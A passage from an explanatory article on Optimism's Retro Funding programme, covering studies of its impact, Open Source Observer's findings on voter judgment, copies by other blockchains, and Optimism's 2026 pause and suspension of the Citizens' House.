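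In *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, Cervone instead looked at what happened to projects after they received money. The number of developers working on them had risen since Round 3, even compared with other cryptocurrency projects that had never received retroactive funding. The money may have helped, but voters may also have picked projects that were already growing. The comparison also doesn't test whether the awards matched past merit, because a grant could help a project that had achieved little before.

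After five rounds, Open Source Observer concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging by how much. If so, the premise is only partly right for a programme that has to divide money, because voters could agree on the order of the projects and still give too much to the weaker ones. Open Source Observer also said it did not yet have data showing that retroactive funding produced better outcomes, and recommended combining metrics with expert review.

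Other blockchain communities have copied the model, including Filecoin, Celo and Pocket Network (Owocki, 2026). In *Retroactive Funding*, Owocki lists the quality of evaluation and a bias towards established projects among the unsolved problems.

Optimism itself has stopped running retroactive rounds. In January, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would not run for at least 12 months and that the community might put the roughly 775 million OP reserved for it to other uses. The reasons were strategic, including a new focus on business customers and on developing Optimism's own software. In June, Optimism's *Governance Update #12* indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, the chamber responsible for retroactive funding, citing low and falling participation. It also announced a proposal to give the Optimism Foundation control of the community's treasury.
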